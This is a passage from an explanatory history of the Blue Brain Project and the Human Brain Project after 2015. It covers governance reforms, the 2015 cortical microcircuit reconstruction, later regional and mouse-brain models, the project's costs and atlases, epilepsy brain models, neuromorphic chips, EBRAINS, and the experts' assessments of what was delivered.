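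The harshest findings concerned conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which distributed money among 112 institutions. The board funded Markram's own projects and those of several other board members. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards to which he reported. Dayan told Scientific American that governing large science projects was not especially difficult, and that he could not remember one of this size being run so badly.

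The mediators criticised the HBP for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, which had damaged its credibility. They advised the directors to replace the single large simulation with smaller, well-defined computing problems, each modelling particular elements of the brain's anatomy and function, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). This was perhaps their most useful advice, since a team can finish a small, well-defined problem and show that it has. They also wanted the project to restore cognitive neuroscience to its core and include experiments with primates, the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

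These additions would cost money, which was already short. According to Research Professional News, the mediators warned of three financial pressures: less money from the EU, wider scientific goals, and national agencies reluctant to become partners. The mediators' own recommendations would widen the goals further.

Some people close to the project blamed the Commission for the exaggerated promises. Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director in 2015, described meetings in which somebody asks for a more exciting text, the writers promise more, and then everyone, including the scientists, repeats it. A jury of 25 chose the two Flagships, and according to Scientific American, only one member was definitely a neuroscientist. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich and one of the mediators, thought the real problem was EU decision-making. These incentives probably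 helped the promises persist, but they can't explain where the ten-year claim came from, because Markram made it at TED a year before the competition opened.

### How Markram lost control

The board of directors acted before the mediators had published anything. On 26 February 2015 it voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), and the board's 22 members took over the committee's decisions. Markram, Frackowiak and Meier all lost their executive powers as a result.

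A few days later the Commission released a review of the project's first year by a panel whose members' names it kept secret, despite the letter. The reviewers called for "important corrective actions" by June, wanted decisions to be "simple, fair, and transparent", and told the HBP to avoid unrealistic expectations "at all costs". Markram called the recommendations constructive, according to *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* in Science|Business. The HBP's slides for its funders describe the review as positive, which is partly true, because the reviewers had found decent progress in some subprojects.

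The board voted on 18 March to adopt Marquardt's recommendations, and the full report came out the next day. A group of current and former heads of international scientific organisations, including CERN and the European Space Agency, then helped design a new structure. The table compares some of the mediators' main recommendations with what had happened by September 2015.

| Recommendation | Position in September 2015 |
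|---|---|
| Bring back cognitive neuroscience | Open call from May to July; four projects chosen, €8 million in total |
| End the concentration of power | Executive committee gone; new structure designed, with a Stakeholder Board at the top and separate bodies for management and science |
| Hand the management to an independent organisation | Planned; EPFL still coordinator |
| Break the simulation into smaller problems | Revised plan not yet published |

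The €8 million was about 9% of the €89 million the HBP expected from the Commission for the two years from April 2016. The funding brought cognitive neuroscience back into the core, but with four projects where there had once been 18 laboratories. The new rules required every group in the consortium, including Markram's, to reapply for funding every two years.

The critics were only partly satisfied. Moshe Abeles, an Israeli brain researcher who had signed the letter, agreed that the organisers should make "less bombastic claims" but didn't see that this changed anything in practice. Six months after the vote, Mainen told Science|Business that things had gone in the right direction but perhaps not far enough (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, 2015). He and Dayan were waiting for the new partnership agreement to see whether the project had really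 accepted the scientific advice. The HBP's slides from that month still listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things the project would develop, without naming a species or a date.

Moving the management out of EPFL took much longer. The HBP's members founded a separate non-profit organisation, EBRAINS, in August 2019, and it replaced EPFL as the project's coordinator on 1 March 2021, according to a report by EBRAINS. That was six years after the mediators' advice and two and a half years before the project ended.

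Markram remained a member of the consortium but no longer led it. By the autumn of 2015, according to Scientific American, the HBP's management had ordered him not to speak to the press, and he had stopped going to internal meetings and sent a representative instead. Ebell later described the period as one of "existential challenges" in his slides *HBP update* (Ebell, 2016). Markram still had Blue Brain, which had its own Swiss funding. Ten years after he founded it, its critics were still waiting for a comprehensive, peer-reviewed account of what it had found.

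## What Blue Brain built after the promise, 2015–2025

Blue Brain published the full account of its work in the journal *Cell* on 8 October 2015, six years after the TED talk. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, by Markram, Muller and 80 colleagues (2015), described a "first-draft digital reconstruction" of a piece of cortex from two-week-old rats. The reconstruction contains about 31,000 neurons, roughly one in 6,400 of a rat's total, and about 37 million synapses in 0.29 cubic millimetres. Researchers had collected much of the data before Blue Brain began, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel between 1996 and 2002, with money from the US Navy's research office.

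### How the reconstruction works

The team measured a sample of the tissue and computed the rest. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from the hind-limb area of the cortex and filled them with a stain. In 2,052 of them the stain was good enough for experts to classify the cell's shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. From these cells and published reports, they identified 55 shape types. From recordings of more than 3,900 neurons, they identified 11 firing patterns, such as steady firing, bursting and stuttering. Most inhibitory shapes occur with several firing patterns, so combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 types. Slicing the tissue had cut off many branches, so the team used a program to restore the missing ends. Another program made varied copies of each cell by slightly changing the lengths and angles of its branches.

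The team then had to decide how large a piece to build. The hind-limb area has no visible columns, so the researchers defined a unit themselves. They widened a cylinder until the dendrites at its centre were nearly as dense as they would ever get, which happened at a radius of 210 micrometres. The cortex there is 2,082 micrometres deep, so the volume is

π × 0.21² × 2.082 ≈ 0.29 cubic millimetres.

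Cell counts in six animals gave a density of 108,662 neurons per cubic millimetre, or about 31,300 in the whole piece of tissue. Earlier studies had reported 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, which would have put 11,500 to 23,000 neurons in the same volume, closer to the 10,000 that Markram assumed for a column in 2006.

Software placed the neurons in 310 thin vertical stacks, at random heights within their layers. For each position, it selected a shape from the best-fitting 8% of the available cells, so that the branches ended in the same layers as real ones.

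With the cells in place, the software searched for contacts between them, as it had for the first column. It found about 638 million, 17 times the number of synapses it finally kept. If every contact were a synapse, some types of cell would connect to almost all their neighbours, but recordings show that they don't. The software therefore pruned the contacts in three steps.

1. It removed a random share of all contacts, which got rid of pairs of cells joined by implausibly many.
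2. It removed the pairs joined by too few contacts, because real connections usually consist of several synapses.
3. It removed whole connections at random until the spacing of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses sit, matched measurements.

About 8 million connections remained, with 4.5 synapses each on average, and each neuron sent signals to about 255 others.

To give the cells electrical properties, the team fitted the amounts of up to 13 kinds of ion channel in the way described earlier for the first column, then copied the fitted values into other cells of the same type. It tested these cells with stimuli not used in the fitting and kept the roughly 40% that behaved within the range of real neurons.

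Finally, the team gave each synapse a strength and a pattern of response to repeated spikes. Some synapses grow weaker with each spike in a quick series, some grow stronger, and some hardly change. The team assigned these behaviours using five general rules drawn from published recordings. Under one rule, every connection between two pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, weakened with use.

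When the team entered the published values for synaptic strength, the simulated cells responded too weakly. Markram and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the strength of excitatory synapses about threefold and inhibitory ones about twofold, and they raised the values until the responses matched. Other studies gave some support for this, and the team had already checked the shapes of the neurons and the number of synapses. But raising the strengths would also have hidden any fault elsewhere in the model that weakened the responses.

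### Why the team predicted the wiring

Nobody had measured the wiring of this tissue. The 55 types of cell allow 3,025 possible kinds of connection, of which the software classed 1,941 as plausible. Distinguishing cells by firing pattern as well raises the number to 27,625. Measuring one kind requires finding two connected cells of the right types and recording from both at once, and the team considered it unfeasible to do this for all of them. The team calibrated the strengths on nine kinds of connection and used averages for broad classes, such as excitatory to inhibitory, for the rest.

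The argument for predicting the wiring is that the density of neurons, the lengths of their branches and the number of synapses in a block of tissue constrain one another, so researchers can sometimes calculate a missing value from the others or spot a wrong one. For example, the published neuron densities were too low to account for the known number of synapses, so the team counted again and found more neurons.

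Because the circuit is statistical, the team could build it repeatedly with different random choices. It made seven versions from the measurements of each of five animals and another seven from the averages, 42 in all. Among the seven built from the averages, the total number of synapses varied by little more than 1% as the random choices changed. All 42 versions rely on the same wiring rules, however, and would share any error in them.

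The prediction also covers only connections between neurons within the piece. The team estimated that another 147 million synapses on these cells belong to axons from elsewhere in the brain, so only one synapse in five comes from a neuron in the model.

### How it did on data held back as tests

Markram and colleagues set aside many measurements when building the circuit, then compared the finished circuit with them. The table shows the main comparisons in the Cell article. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's values rose and fell exactly in line with the measured ones.

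| Measurement held back | Result |
|---|---|
| Positions of inhibitory cells carrying seven marker proteins | correlation 0.65 |
| Variation in a synapse's response from one spike to the next | correlation 0.8 |
| Strength of ten kinds of connection | correlation 0.6 |
| All synapses in the volume, counted by electron microscope | 182 million counted, 184 million predicted |
| Response to the touch of one whisker | timing similar, but too few cells that reduced their firing |
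| Cells that fire with the crowd ("choristers") or apart from it ("soloists") | both present, somewhat too many choristers |
| Precise sequences of spikes in groups of three cells | present at one calcium level, absent at a lower one |

A correlation of 0.6 means that the model accounts for about a third of the variation between the ten kinds of connection. This is better than guessing but not precise, and the team called its result a draft. The near-perfect match in the synapse count is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted total depends on dendrite length and an assumed number of synapses per micrometre, so it would be much the same if the software had connected the wrong cells.

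The last three rows come from experiments on living animals, many of them adults, and on other parts of the cortex. The team changed none of the model's parameters to match them, a policy it called "zero tweak". That answers part of the old complaint about adjustable numbers, but the team still chose which experiments to copy and the calcium level for the simulations.

### The calcium result

Calcium in the fluid around neurons affects how likely a spike is to release transmitter at a synapse. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre. In a living brain the level is about 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 when the animal falls asleep.

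The team simulated a slice of about 140,000 neurons at different calcium levels. At 2 millimoles per litre, neurons throughout the slice fired together in bursts about once a second, as they do in real slices. At 1 millimole the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly, out of step with one another. Calcium affects some types of synapse more than others, so lowering it from 2 to 1.3 millimoles shifted the balance between excitation and inhibition about 3.5-fold towards inhibition. The circuit switched abruptly from one state to the other at between 1.23 and 1.31 millimoles, depending on which animal's measurements the team used.

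The researchers then tried the same thing on slices of real tissue. They placed the slices on a grid of 60 electrodes, lowered the calcium, and saw the slow bursts give way to irregular firing. This harder test, which the first column never underwent, produced the strongest result in the article.

The two states also handled signals differently in the simulation. The team activated fibres from the thalamus, the structure that relays sensory signals to the cortex. At high calcium, four active fibres were enough to set off a wave that spread across the whole circuit. At 1.25 millimoles, the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed local, as it must for the cortex to tell one place on the skin from another.

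The simulations of living animals gave their best results close to the transition, at calcium levels of 1.25 to 1.27 millimoles. By the team's own figures, that is the level of a brain falling asleep, not a waking one, and at 1 millimole the three-cell sequences vanished. Theorists had already shown with much simpler networks that changing the balance of excitation and inhibition changes a network's state. The Cell article added a specific biological cause. A network of point neurons with the same calcium-sensitive synapses might well have switched too, so the result does not show that a simulation needs every branch and ion channel.

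Blue Brain's later work gave a reason to doubt that simulations need such detailed neuron models. In January 2020, according to the Blue Brain Project, its researchers and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem introduced Neuron_Reduce, a method for simplifying these models. The simplified cells turn input into output in nearly the same way and run much faster.

### Tissue without a function

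The circuit matched measured biology (reading 2) better than any of Blue Brain's earlier models, but it made much less progress toward behaving like a brain (reading 3). Like the first column, it performed no task and had no body. It also could not learn, because the team had left out plasticity. Other omissions included glia, blood vessels and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions.

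The circuit came closest to performing a function in an experiment on telling two inputs apart. The team stimulated it at two places and checked whether single cells in the fifth layer spiked differently. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. The timing of the first spike was more informative than the number of spikes. But the researchers made this comparison with a statistical test, and nothing in the circuit used the difference. The experiment therefore shows only that the information was in the circuit, in the same limited sense that Markram had said at TED that the rose was somewhere in the column.

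The following year, Javier DeFelipe, a neuroanatomist in Madrid and one of the article's senior authors, took up a related doubt about what anyone can learn from a simulated circuit that is incomplete or mixes data from different brain regions. In *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*, he pointed out that Blue Brain's circuit used data from young rats but reproduced findings from adult animals, other regions and even other species. He and his co-authors had proposed that such findings come from basic properties shared by all cortex.

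That is a reasonable defence of a mixed model, but it also weakens the case for detail. If the same activity appears in young and old animals, in different regions and in different species, it does not depend much on the details that differ among them, and a simpler model might reproduce it just as well. The defence also doesn't address the missing function, since a circuit can have the right rhythms without doing anything useful.

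For several years Blue Brain ran simulated experiments on the circuit. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte et al., 2019) reported that the cells as a group could still respond reliably to weak input despite three sources of random variation, including the chance release of transmitter at each synapse. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* (Newton et al., 2021) joined seven copies of the circuit and simulated what a camera would record from tissue stained with a dye that reacts to voltage. Studies like these can help experimenters interpret their recordings.

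### From one circuit to eight regions

In September 2023 Blue Brain released a much larger model of eight neighbouring subregions of the rat's somatosensory cortex, the part that handles touch. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* that it has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. That is about 134 times as many neurons as in the 2015 model, and about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain. Each neuron has about 3,400 synapses, three times as many as before, largely because the model includes connections between the subregions.

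The team filled a digital atlas of the rat's cortex with simulated neurons rather than stacking identical hexagons, so the model follows its real curves and changes in thickness. The shape of the cortex had a surprisingly large effect on how much each layer contributes to a neuron's connections. A separate method supplied the longer connections, because most of the traced cells came from slices, which do not preserve the details of an axon more than a millimetre from the cell body.

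The larger model still relies heavily on data generalised from mouse to rat, from adult to young animals, and from one region of cortex to another. Dendrites fill 23 to 47% of the simulated tissue, close to published measurements, but axons fill only 2 to 11%, compared with 17 to 24% in real tissue. The researchers attribute the gap to the model leaving out the many axons that arrive from other parts of the brain.

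By now electron microscopes could show the wiring among several thousand neurons, so the team could check its rules against a real connectome. The comparison partly supports Seung's doubts about predicting the wiring from overlapping branches. For excitatory neurons, overlap combined with the rule that connections consist of several synapses was enough to predict the wiring, and for one class of inhibitory neurons overlap alone predicted which parts of other cells they target. Two other inhibitory classes have target preferences that overlap does not explain. The team added these preferences and published the model with and without them so that others can test their effect. The comparison covers one sample of cortex, and the rules may not hold in regions built differently.

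*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers the model's electrical activity. Reimann and colleagues say this companion paper describes activity that resembles a living animal's and simulations that explore the causes of published experimental results. Both papers appeared in eLife, whose editors graded the anatomy paper "valuable", the fourth-highest of five levels of importance, and "solid", the fourth-highest of six levels of evidence.

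Reimann and colleagues accept that a model of this kind will always lag behind the latest results, because neuroscience moves fast and nobody can say which finding to add next. They therefore published the model with its known weaknesses and the software for changing it.

### The mouse brain

In its last years Blue Brain worked mainly towards a model of a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The model needed the positions of the cells, their shapes, and the wiring between them.

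To position the cells, the project published a digital atlas in 2018 that estimates the number of cells in every region. An update in February 2023, after four years of work, added more types of inhibitory neuron. Hand tracing could not supply the shapes of millions of different cells, so in 2022 the team presented an algorithm that learns a neuron type's branching pattern from a few examples and generates any number of new dendrites. A 2024 preprint described a way to generate the long axons that link distant regions.

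In August 2019, Blue Brain published a wiring diagram of the neocortex with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. It generated the diagram using rules that predict which neurons connect, which it had derived by combining two large datasets. The paper's title called the diagram a "null model", meaning a baseline to compare with real wiring. Blue Brain announced that it would be the basis of "the world's largest-scale simulations of detailed neural circuits".

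The detailed mouse circuit that the project highlighted in 2023 was far smaller. It models part of the thalamus with 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses, and it reproduced several experimental findings on waking and sleep. Blue Brain also took part in a full-scale model of one region of the rat's hippocampus, published in 2024. This extended the method beyond the layered cortex the team had developed it for. In 2022 the team published a rule for how synapses between pyramidal cells strengthen and weaken, which began to fill a gap in the 2015 circuit.

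### How the project defined success

Blue Brain ended in December 2024, after almost twenty years of Swiss federal funding. At TED in 2009, Markram had described its mission as building a model of the human brain. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* instead defined the mission as overcoming "most of the major obstacles" to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains, along with parts of rat and human brains. The goal had become knowing how to build such models, mainly of the mouse.

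The project said that these models represent average information about neurons and their connections and are not "exact digital twins of a specific brain". Some are detailed, while the lesser-known areas of the mouse brain have only simplified models. Simplifying is sensible where data is scarce, but it means the project did not model the whole mouse brain in the detail Markram had demanded of IBM in 2009.

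The Blue Brain Project went further on its home page, where it wrote that it had developed "all the main algorithms" needed for biologically faithful digital copies of the brain. The last of the nine it listed was for simulating, among other things, the whole mouse brain. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists the papers behind these claims, but none of their titles reports a simulation of activity in a whole mouse brain. Under the milestone for checking that digital tissue is faithful to biology, the project listed three papers, all on rats: the Cell article and the papers on the models of the hippocampus and the eight regions. The published evidence therefore better supports a claim that the project had methods for building a digital mouse brain than a claim that it had built an accurate one. For the human brain, the project claimed only an "initial draft" of a part.

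The outcome looks better when compared with Markram's 2006 plan for a template column that others could extend. His team built the column and extended its method to other regions, and anyone can use the software and data. But the plan also depended on other laboratories adopting the approach and using it to build the rest of the brain, and that part remained largely undone.

In October 2024, near the end of the project, Blue Brain previewed an online platform at Neuroscience 2024, a conference in Chicago with more than 22,000 scientists. According to EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024), the platform draws on a petabyte of data, with more than 5,000 traced neurons, over 100,000 electrical recordings, hundreds of neuron models and more than 260 public collections of code and data. Users can change a model and rerun Blue Brain's virtual experiments. Nearly 200 people came to the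 workshops, a fair turnout for specialist software, though under 1% of those at the conference.

The work then passed to the Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation that opened in March 2025. It offers virtual laboratories where users can explore, build and simulate brain tissue. The Blue Brain Project wrote that users would be able to simulate parts of brains or entire ones, "potentially for any species, age, gender, or condition". The final versions of Blue Brain's two papers on the rat's cortex came out on 20 January 2026, more than a year after the project closed.

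## What the Human Brain Project delivered by 2023

From 2016 the main job of the Human Brain Project (HBP) was to build tools for other researchers. After the Commission reviewed the first year, the managers gave infrastructure more weight in the project's objectives, according to *The Human Brain Project* (2016) by Amunts, Ebell and colleagues. This infrastructure was databases, software and computing services that any brain researcher could use. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at the Jülich research centre, became the HBP's scientific director in 2016.

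Amunts and colleagues presented this as a confirmation of the original objective. They were partly right, because the proposal of October 2012 had already promised a new computing infrastructure. But the proposal had also said that the HBP would "ultimately" emulate the computational capabilities of the brain, and that goal was gone by 2016. The closest remaining plan was to model a whole mouse brain as large populations of neurons, with a few equations describing the average activity of each population.

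From April 2016, the Commission funded the HBP through two successive two-year grants, followed by one of three and a half years that took the project to its end. Before each grant, the HBP had to submit a formal proposal and pass a review, and it could use the renewal to add partners or remove those who had contributed too little. This let the Commission check the work regularly, but it also favoured things a team could finish in two years, such as a software release or a new set of brain maps, over a simulated human brain, which would have needed steady funding for much longer.

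In 2016 the HBP opened six online platforms, covering brain data, simulation, supercomputing, medical data, robotics and brain-like computer chips. Amunts later admitted the platforms were "rather independent" at first. Much of the remaining work went into joining them into one system, EBRAINS.

### What it cost

The Human Brain Project put its total cost at €607 million "including partner contributions", but *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's official evaluation by five outside experts, described the whole €607 million as EU funding.

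The two labels for the €607 million can't both be right, and the project's own is the better one. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American's reprint of a Nature feature from August 2023, splits the sum into €406 million from the EU and the rest from elsewhere. The evaluators list the HBP's brochures among their evidence, so they probably took the total from there and mislabelled it.

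The table compares the outcome with the budget the team had drawn up in 2012.

| | Planned in 2012 | Received by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €643 million (requested) | €406 million |
| Other sources | about €547 million | about €201 million |
| Total | €1.19 billion | €607 million |

The Commission paid about 63% of what the team had asked for, and other sources provided about 37% of what it had hoped for. The comparison is rough, because the €201 million from other sources may not include all the national grants to partnering projects. Even so, Frégnac and Laurent's description of the partnering half as "entirely hypothetical" was closer to the truth than the announcement of a billion euros. The EU paid an average of about €40 million a year, less than half the €100 million ceiling in the original Flagship plan.

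### The human brain atlas

The HBP's most widely praised product is a digital atlas of the human brain. To make it, researchers cut brains from deceased donors into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and photographed each slice. Software then reassembled the images in three dimensions. The researchers drew borders between brain areas where the size, density and layering of the cells changed.

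The borders between brain areas differ from person to person, so the atlas gives probabilities. If a point lies inside an area in seven brains out of ten, the map for that area gives the point a value of 70%. By the end of the project the atlas had maps of more than 200 areas, most of which nobody had described before. It also includes BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly single-cell resolution, which Amunts and others published in 2013, the year the HBP began.

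The atlas lets researchers see distinctions that an ordinary brain scan does not show. Its cell maps, for example, divide the front tip of the brain into two areas with no visible border on a scan. In one study, researchers laid these maps over scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. The groups differed most clearly in the inner area on the left side, where the patients had lost volume. HBP researchers also identified six new areas in the prefrontal cortex, which contribute to memory, language, attention and music processing, according to Scientific American.

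None of this required a simulated brain. The atlas could help someone build one, because it shows where each area lies and how its cells are arranged, but it is not a connectome. The same is true of the project's atlases of the rat and macaque brains. Users have downloaded the rat atlas more than 30,000 times.

### Brain models for epilepsy surgery

About 30% of people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. Some can have surgery to remove the tissue where the seizures start, called the epileptogenic zone, but surgeons first have to find it. They usually look for it by recording seizures with electrodes inserted deep into the brain, but the electrodes cover only part of the brain.

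Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University developed a method called the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help with the search. According to *Virtual brain twins*, the software divides the patient's brain into 162 regions using an ordinary MRI scan, then estimates the nerve fibres between the regions from a second type of scan. Each region gets its own copy of the Epileptor, a small set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. In outline, the state ψ of region i changes as

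dψᵢ/dt = L(ψᵢ, eᵢ) + G · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · S(ψᵢ, ψⱼ)

L is the Epileptor, and eᵢ is how excitable region i is. The sum adds the influence S of every other region j, weighted by the strength wᵢⱼ of the fibres connecting j to i, and G scales all the connections together. The software adjusts the excitabilities until the model's seizures resemble those the electrodes recorded. Regions whose excitability exceeds a threshold make up the estimated epileptogenic zone. The researchers can then delete a region from the model and rerun it to see whether the seizures stop.

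The team first tried the method on records from 53 past patients. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* reports that about 60% of the regions the model picked were also in the zone the doctors had identified. The doctors are not always right, so the results for the 25 patients who had surgery are more informative. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that, among those who still had seizures afterwards, surgeons had left in place about 41% of the regions the model had picked. The share was smaller among the patients whose seizures had stopped. This suggests the model was finding tissue that the surgeons had missed, though 25 patients are too few to prove it.

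A clinical trial called EPINOV began in June 2019 to test the method properly. It recruited 356 patients at French hospitals (11 in most accounts, 13 in the Commission's evaluation). According to the trial's registry entry, copied in Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software (VEP)*, the trial assigned patients at random to two groups, and surgeons saw the model's results when planning operations for only one of them. The trial is large for a study of surgery, but it can only detect a fairly big benefit. If the groups are equal in size and about half the patients in each become free of seizures, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points.

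Doctors must wait a year after an operation before calling a patient seizure-free, and Jirsa told MedicalExpo that his team was still waiting for that year to pass after the last operations. On 9 December 2025 he presented first findings at an EBRAINS conference. The programme, EBRAINS's *Epinov trial* (2025), described them as preliminary. His colleague Huifang Wang presented two patients in detail, and for one of them the model indicated that removing less tissue could have been enough to stop the seizures. Only the comparison between the groups can show whether the software improves surgery. Full results do not appear to have been published by October 2026.

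The epilepsy model covers the whole brain, but in very little detail. It has 162 regions, so each set of equations represents about 530 million neurons on average. It is not a whole-brain simulation in the sense used here, which requires a model of every neuron. Henry Markram had argued for nearly the opposite approach, since this model leaves out the cells and fits a few numbers to one patient. Pipa and colleagues called the success of such personal models "unforeseen" and noted that the models cannot yet represent mental processes such as cognition.

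### Computers that imitate neurons

Ordinary supercomputers simulate large networks of neurons slowly and use a great deal of electricity. This is a particular problem for research on learning, which takes hours or days in a real brain. Engineers in the HBP worked on neuromorphic computing, in which the hardware itself works somewhat like a network of neurons.

The project supported two such machines. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, uses many small digital ARM processors, connected by links designed to carry spikes. It updates its neurons once per millisecond and runs at the same speed as a brain, which makes it suitable for controlling robots. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave physically like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. Each module has a silicon wafer with 448 chips. The system runs about 10,000 times faster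 than a brain, so a simulated day takes less than nine seconds.

Both machines existed before the HBP. The project paid mainly for second-generation chips and for the software that let outside researchers use the machines. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run a widely used model of a small piece of cortex in real time. Groups using supercomputers and graphics chips later matched it with newer technology. SpiNNcloud Systems, a company that grew out of the Technical University of Dresden, is selling the second generation and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

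The machines don't depend on a whole-brain simulation. Their neurons are much simpler than Blue Brain's, although the second BrainScaleS chip can model some of a dendrite's branches. The machines were originally meant to model parts of the brain, but artificial intelligence became a large industry during the project, and interest shifted towards saving energy in AI. In 2022 a team in Graz used an Intel chip to cut the energy needed for one AI task by up to a factor of 16.

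### The visual implant

Pieter Roelfsema's group at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in Amsterdam has been working on an implant for people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. The user would wear glasses with a camera, and a pocket computer would turn the camera's images into instructions for electrodes in the visual cortex. A small electrical pulse there makes a person see a dot of light, called a phosphene. Pulses from many electrodes could form a simple shape out of these dots.

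The group tested the technique on monkeys and then on a few blind volunteers. In 2019 its researchers founded a company, Phosphoenix, to develop the implant for patients. Horizon Magazine's *Brain gain* (2023), published by the Commission, credited them with a technology "to restore a degree of sight in the blind". The Human Brain Project was more cautious, describing the early human results as encouraging and the prosthesis as a future prospect.

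The implant needs good knowledge of how the visual cortex represents the visual field, and the group worked with the HBP's brain mappers on this, but it does not need a simulation of the brain. Another medical project did rely on simulation, though only of part of the spinal cord. Researchers at EPFL modelled this region in individual paralysed patients to decide where to place electrodes, and some of the patients were able to stand and walk again.

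### EBRAINS

EBRAINS is a website that gives researchers access to the HBP's data and software. In September 2023 it offered 1,029 datasets and 250 models, along with the atlases and access to the neuromorphic machines. It also has several simulation programs. The Virtual Brain, which the epilepsy work uses, models the average activity of brain regions. NEST simulates large networks of simple spiking neurons, and NEURON and Arbor simulate neurons with their branches. Users can combine these programs, for example to simulate one region neuron by neuron and the rest of the brain as averages.

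EBRAINS contains tools for simulating brains but not a simulated human brain. Detailed large-scale simulation remained a future aim, which the Human Brain Project linked to Europe's first exaflop machines. In 2016 the project set up two pilot supercomputers for its brain researchers, and its computing experts soon concluded that neuroscientists mostly needed somewhere to store and share data, with computing attached, more than time on the largest machines. Markram had assumed nearly the reverse in his 2012 roadmap. Fenix, the network of supercomputing centres that grew out of this, went on to serve 185 projects, 101 of them in computational neuroscience.

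In the year to September 2023, EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. The panel warned that such figures might be biased, because they did not separate people who logged in only once, and that nobody had published the number of users from outside the HBP. There were probably many, since the HBP had only 155 core partners and 33 associated ones. How much the users did there is less clear. In 2024 the human atlas had about 1,500 visitors a month. A platform for analysing hospital data, an early priority of the project, had reached 60 medical centres by 2023, but Pipa and colleagues found that its use had remained limited.

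### How the experts judged it

The HBP set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded its target on nine. Pipa and colleagues describe the indicators as measures of the project's performance and the use of EBRAINS, but do not list all 15. The ones they name count the institutions that used EBRAINS and those that contributed data and models, and none concerns simulating a brain. They also don't say whether the project met or missed its other six targets, or by how much.

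The panel judged the HBP very favourably overall, writing that it had a "transformative impact" on several fields and had achieved its goal of creating an infrastructure. Amunts welcomed this as recognition "from the outside" in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. The panel's members did not work for the HBP, but they had taken part in the Commission's regular reviews of it. Much of their evidence came from the HBP's own reports, and the three interviewees they name, Amunts, the atlas researcher Jan Bjaalie and SpiNNaker's designer Steve Furber, all held senior roles in the project.

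The chapters on individual fields are more critical than the summary. The panel found that the early work on cognition produced no major breakthroughs because it made too little use of the project's resources. Some later studies had no clear connection to the HBP's goals. The work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented", and the researchers had added few of its results to EBRAINS. In robotics, the consortium had only partly connected its robots to its brain models. The panel acknowledged that the attempt to link the smallest parts of the brain to behaviour was still at an early stage, and that most researchers lacked the resources to simulate large models cell by cell.

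Fragmentation was also the main complaint in the Nature feature. Yves Frégnac, who had stayed in the project after criticising it in 2014, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist in Göttingen who had signed the open letter and left, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, thought the project lacked a list of reasonable questions to answer. Jirsa, who sat on the HBP's board, conceded that the robotics group still had "zero link" to the clinical one. He also said researchers now had all the tools to build a real digital twin of a brain, but his own were the 162-region models.

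John Ngai, who directed the American BRAIN Initiative, defended the emphasis on gathering data. He argued that big science doesn't always need a moonshot, especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, and he considered EBRAINS a valuable tool. His argument is a good defence of the project the HBP became, but it counts against the one Markram had advertised, which was a moonshot with very uncertain steps.

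The panel and the critics disagree more about which standard to apply than about the facts. The panel assessed the HBP against its official objectives, which it mostly met, because EBRAINS exists and people use it. But the project did not keep the promise that made it famous. The Nature feature reported that it had not simulated the whole human brain, and the panel's assessment does not contradict this. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that the HBP would have received its money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

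It is harder to say whether the money was well spent. The panel claimed that smaller projects could not have produced these advances, because they tend to involve only one or two disciplines. That is plausible for EBRAINS, which depended on many laboratories agreeing on shared formats, but less convincing for the other results. SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and BigBrain all began outside the HBP, and a single laboratory led the work on the visual implant. Ordinary grants might have supported these just as well, as the signatories of the open letter had argued, but there is no way to test this.

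### EBRAINS since the project ended

In March 2023, while the HBP was still running, the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to sustain EBRAINS. It reopened the call in June after talks with the project, and the second application succeeded. The follow-up project, EBRAINS 2.0, started in January 2024 with €38 million to last until the end of 2026. That is nearly €13 million a year, about a third of what the EU had paid annually for the HBP.

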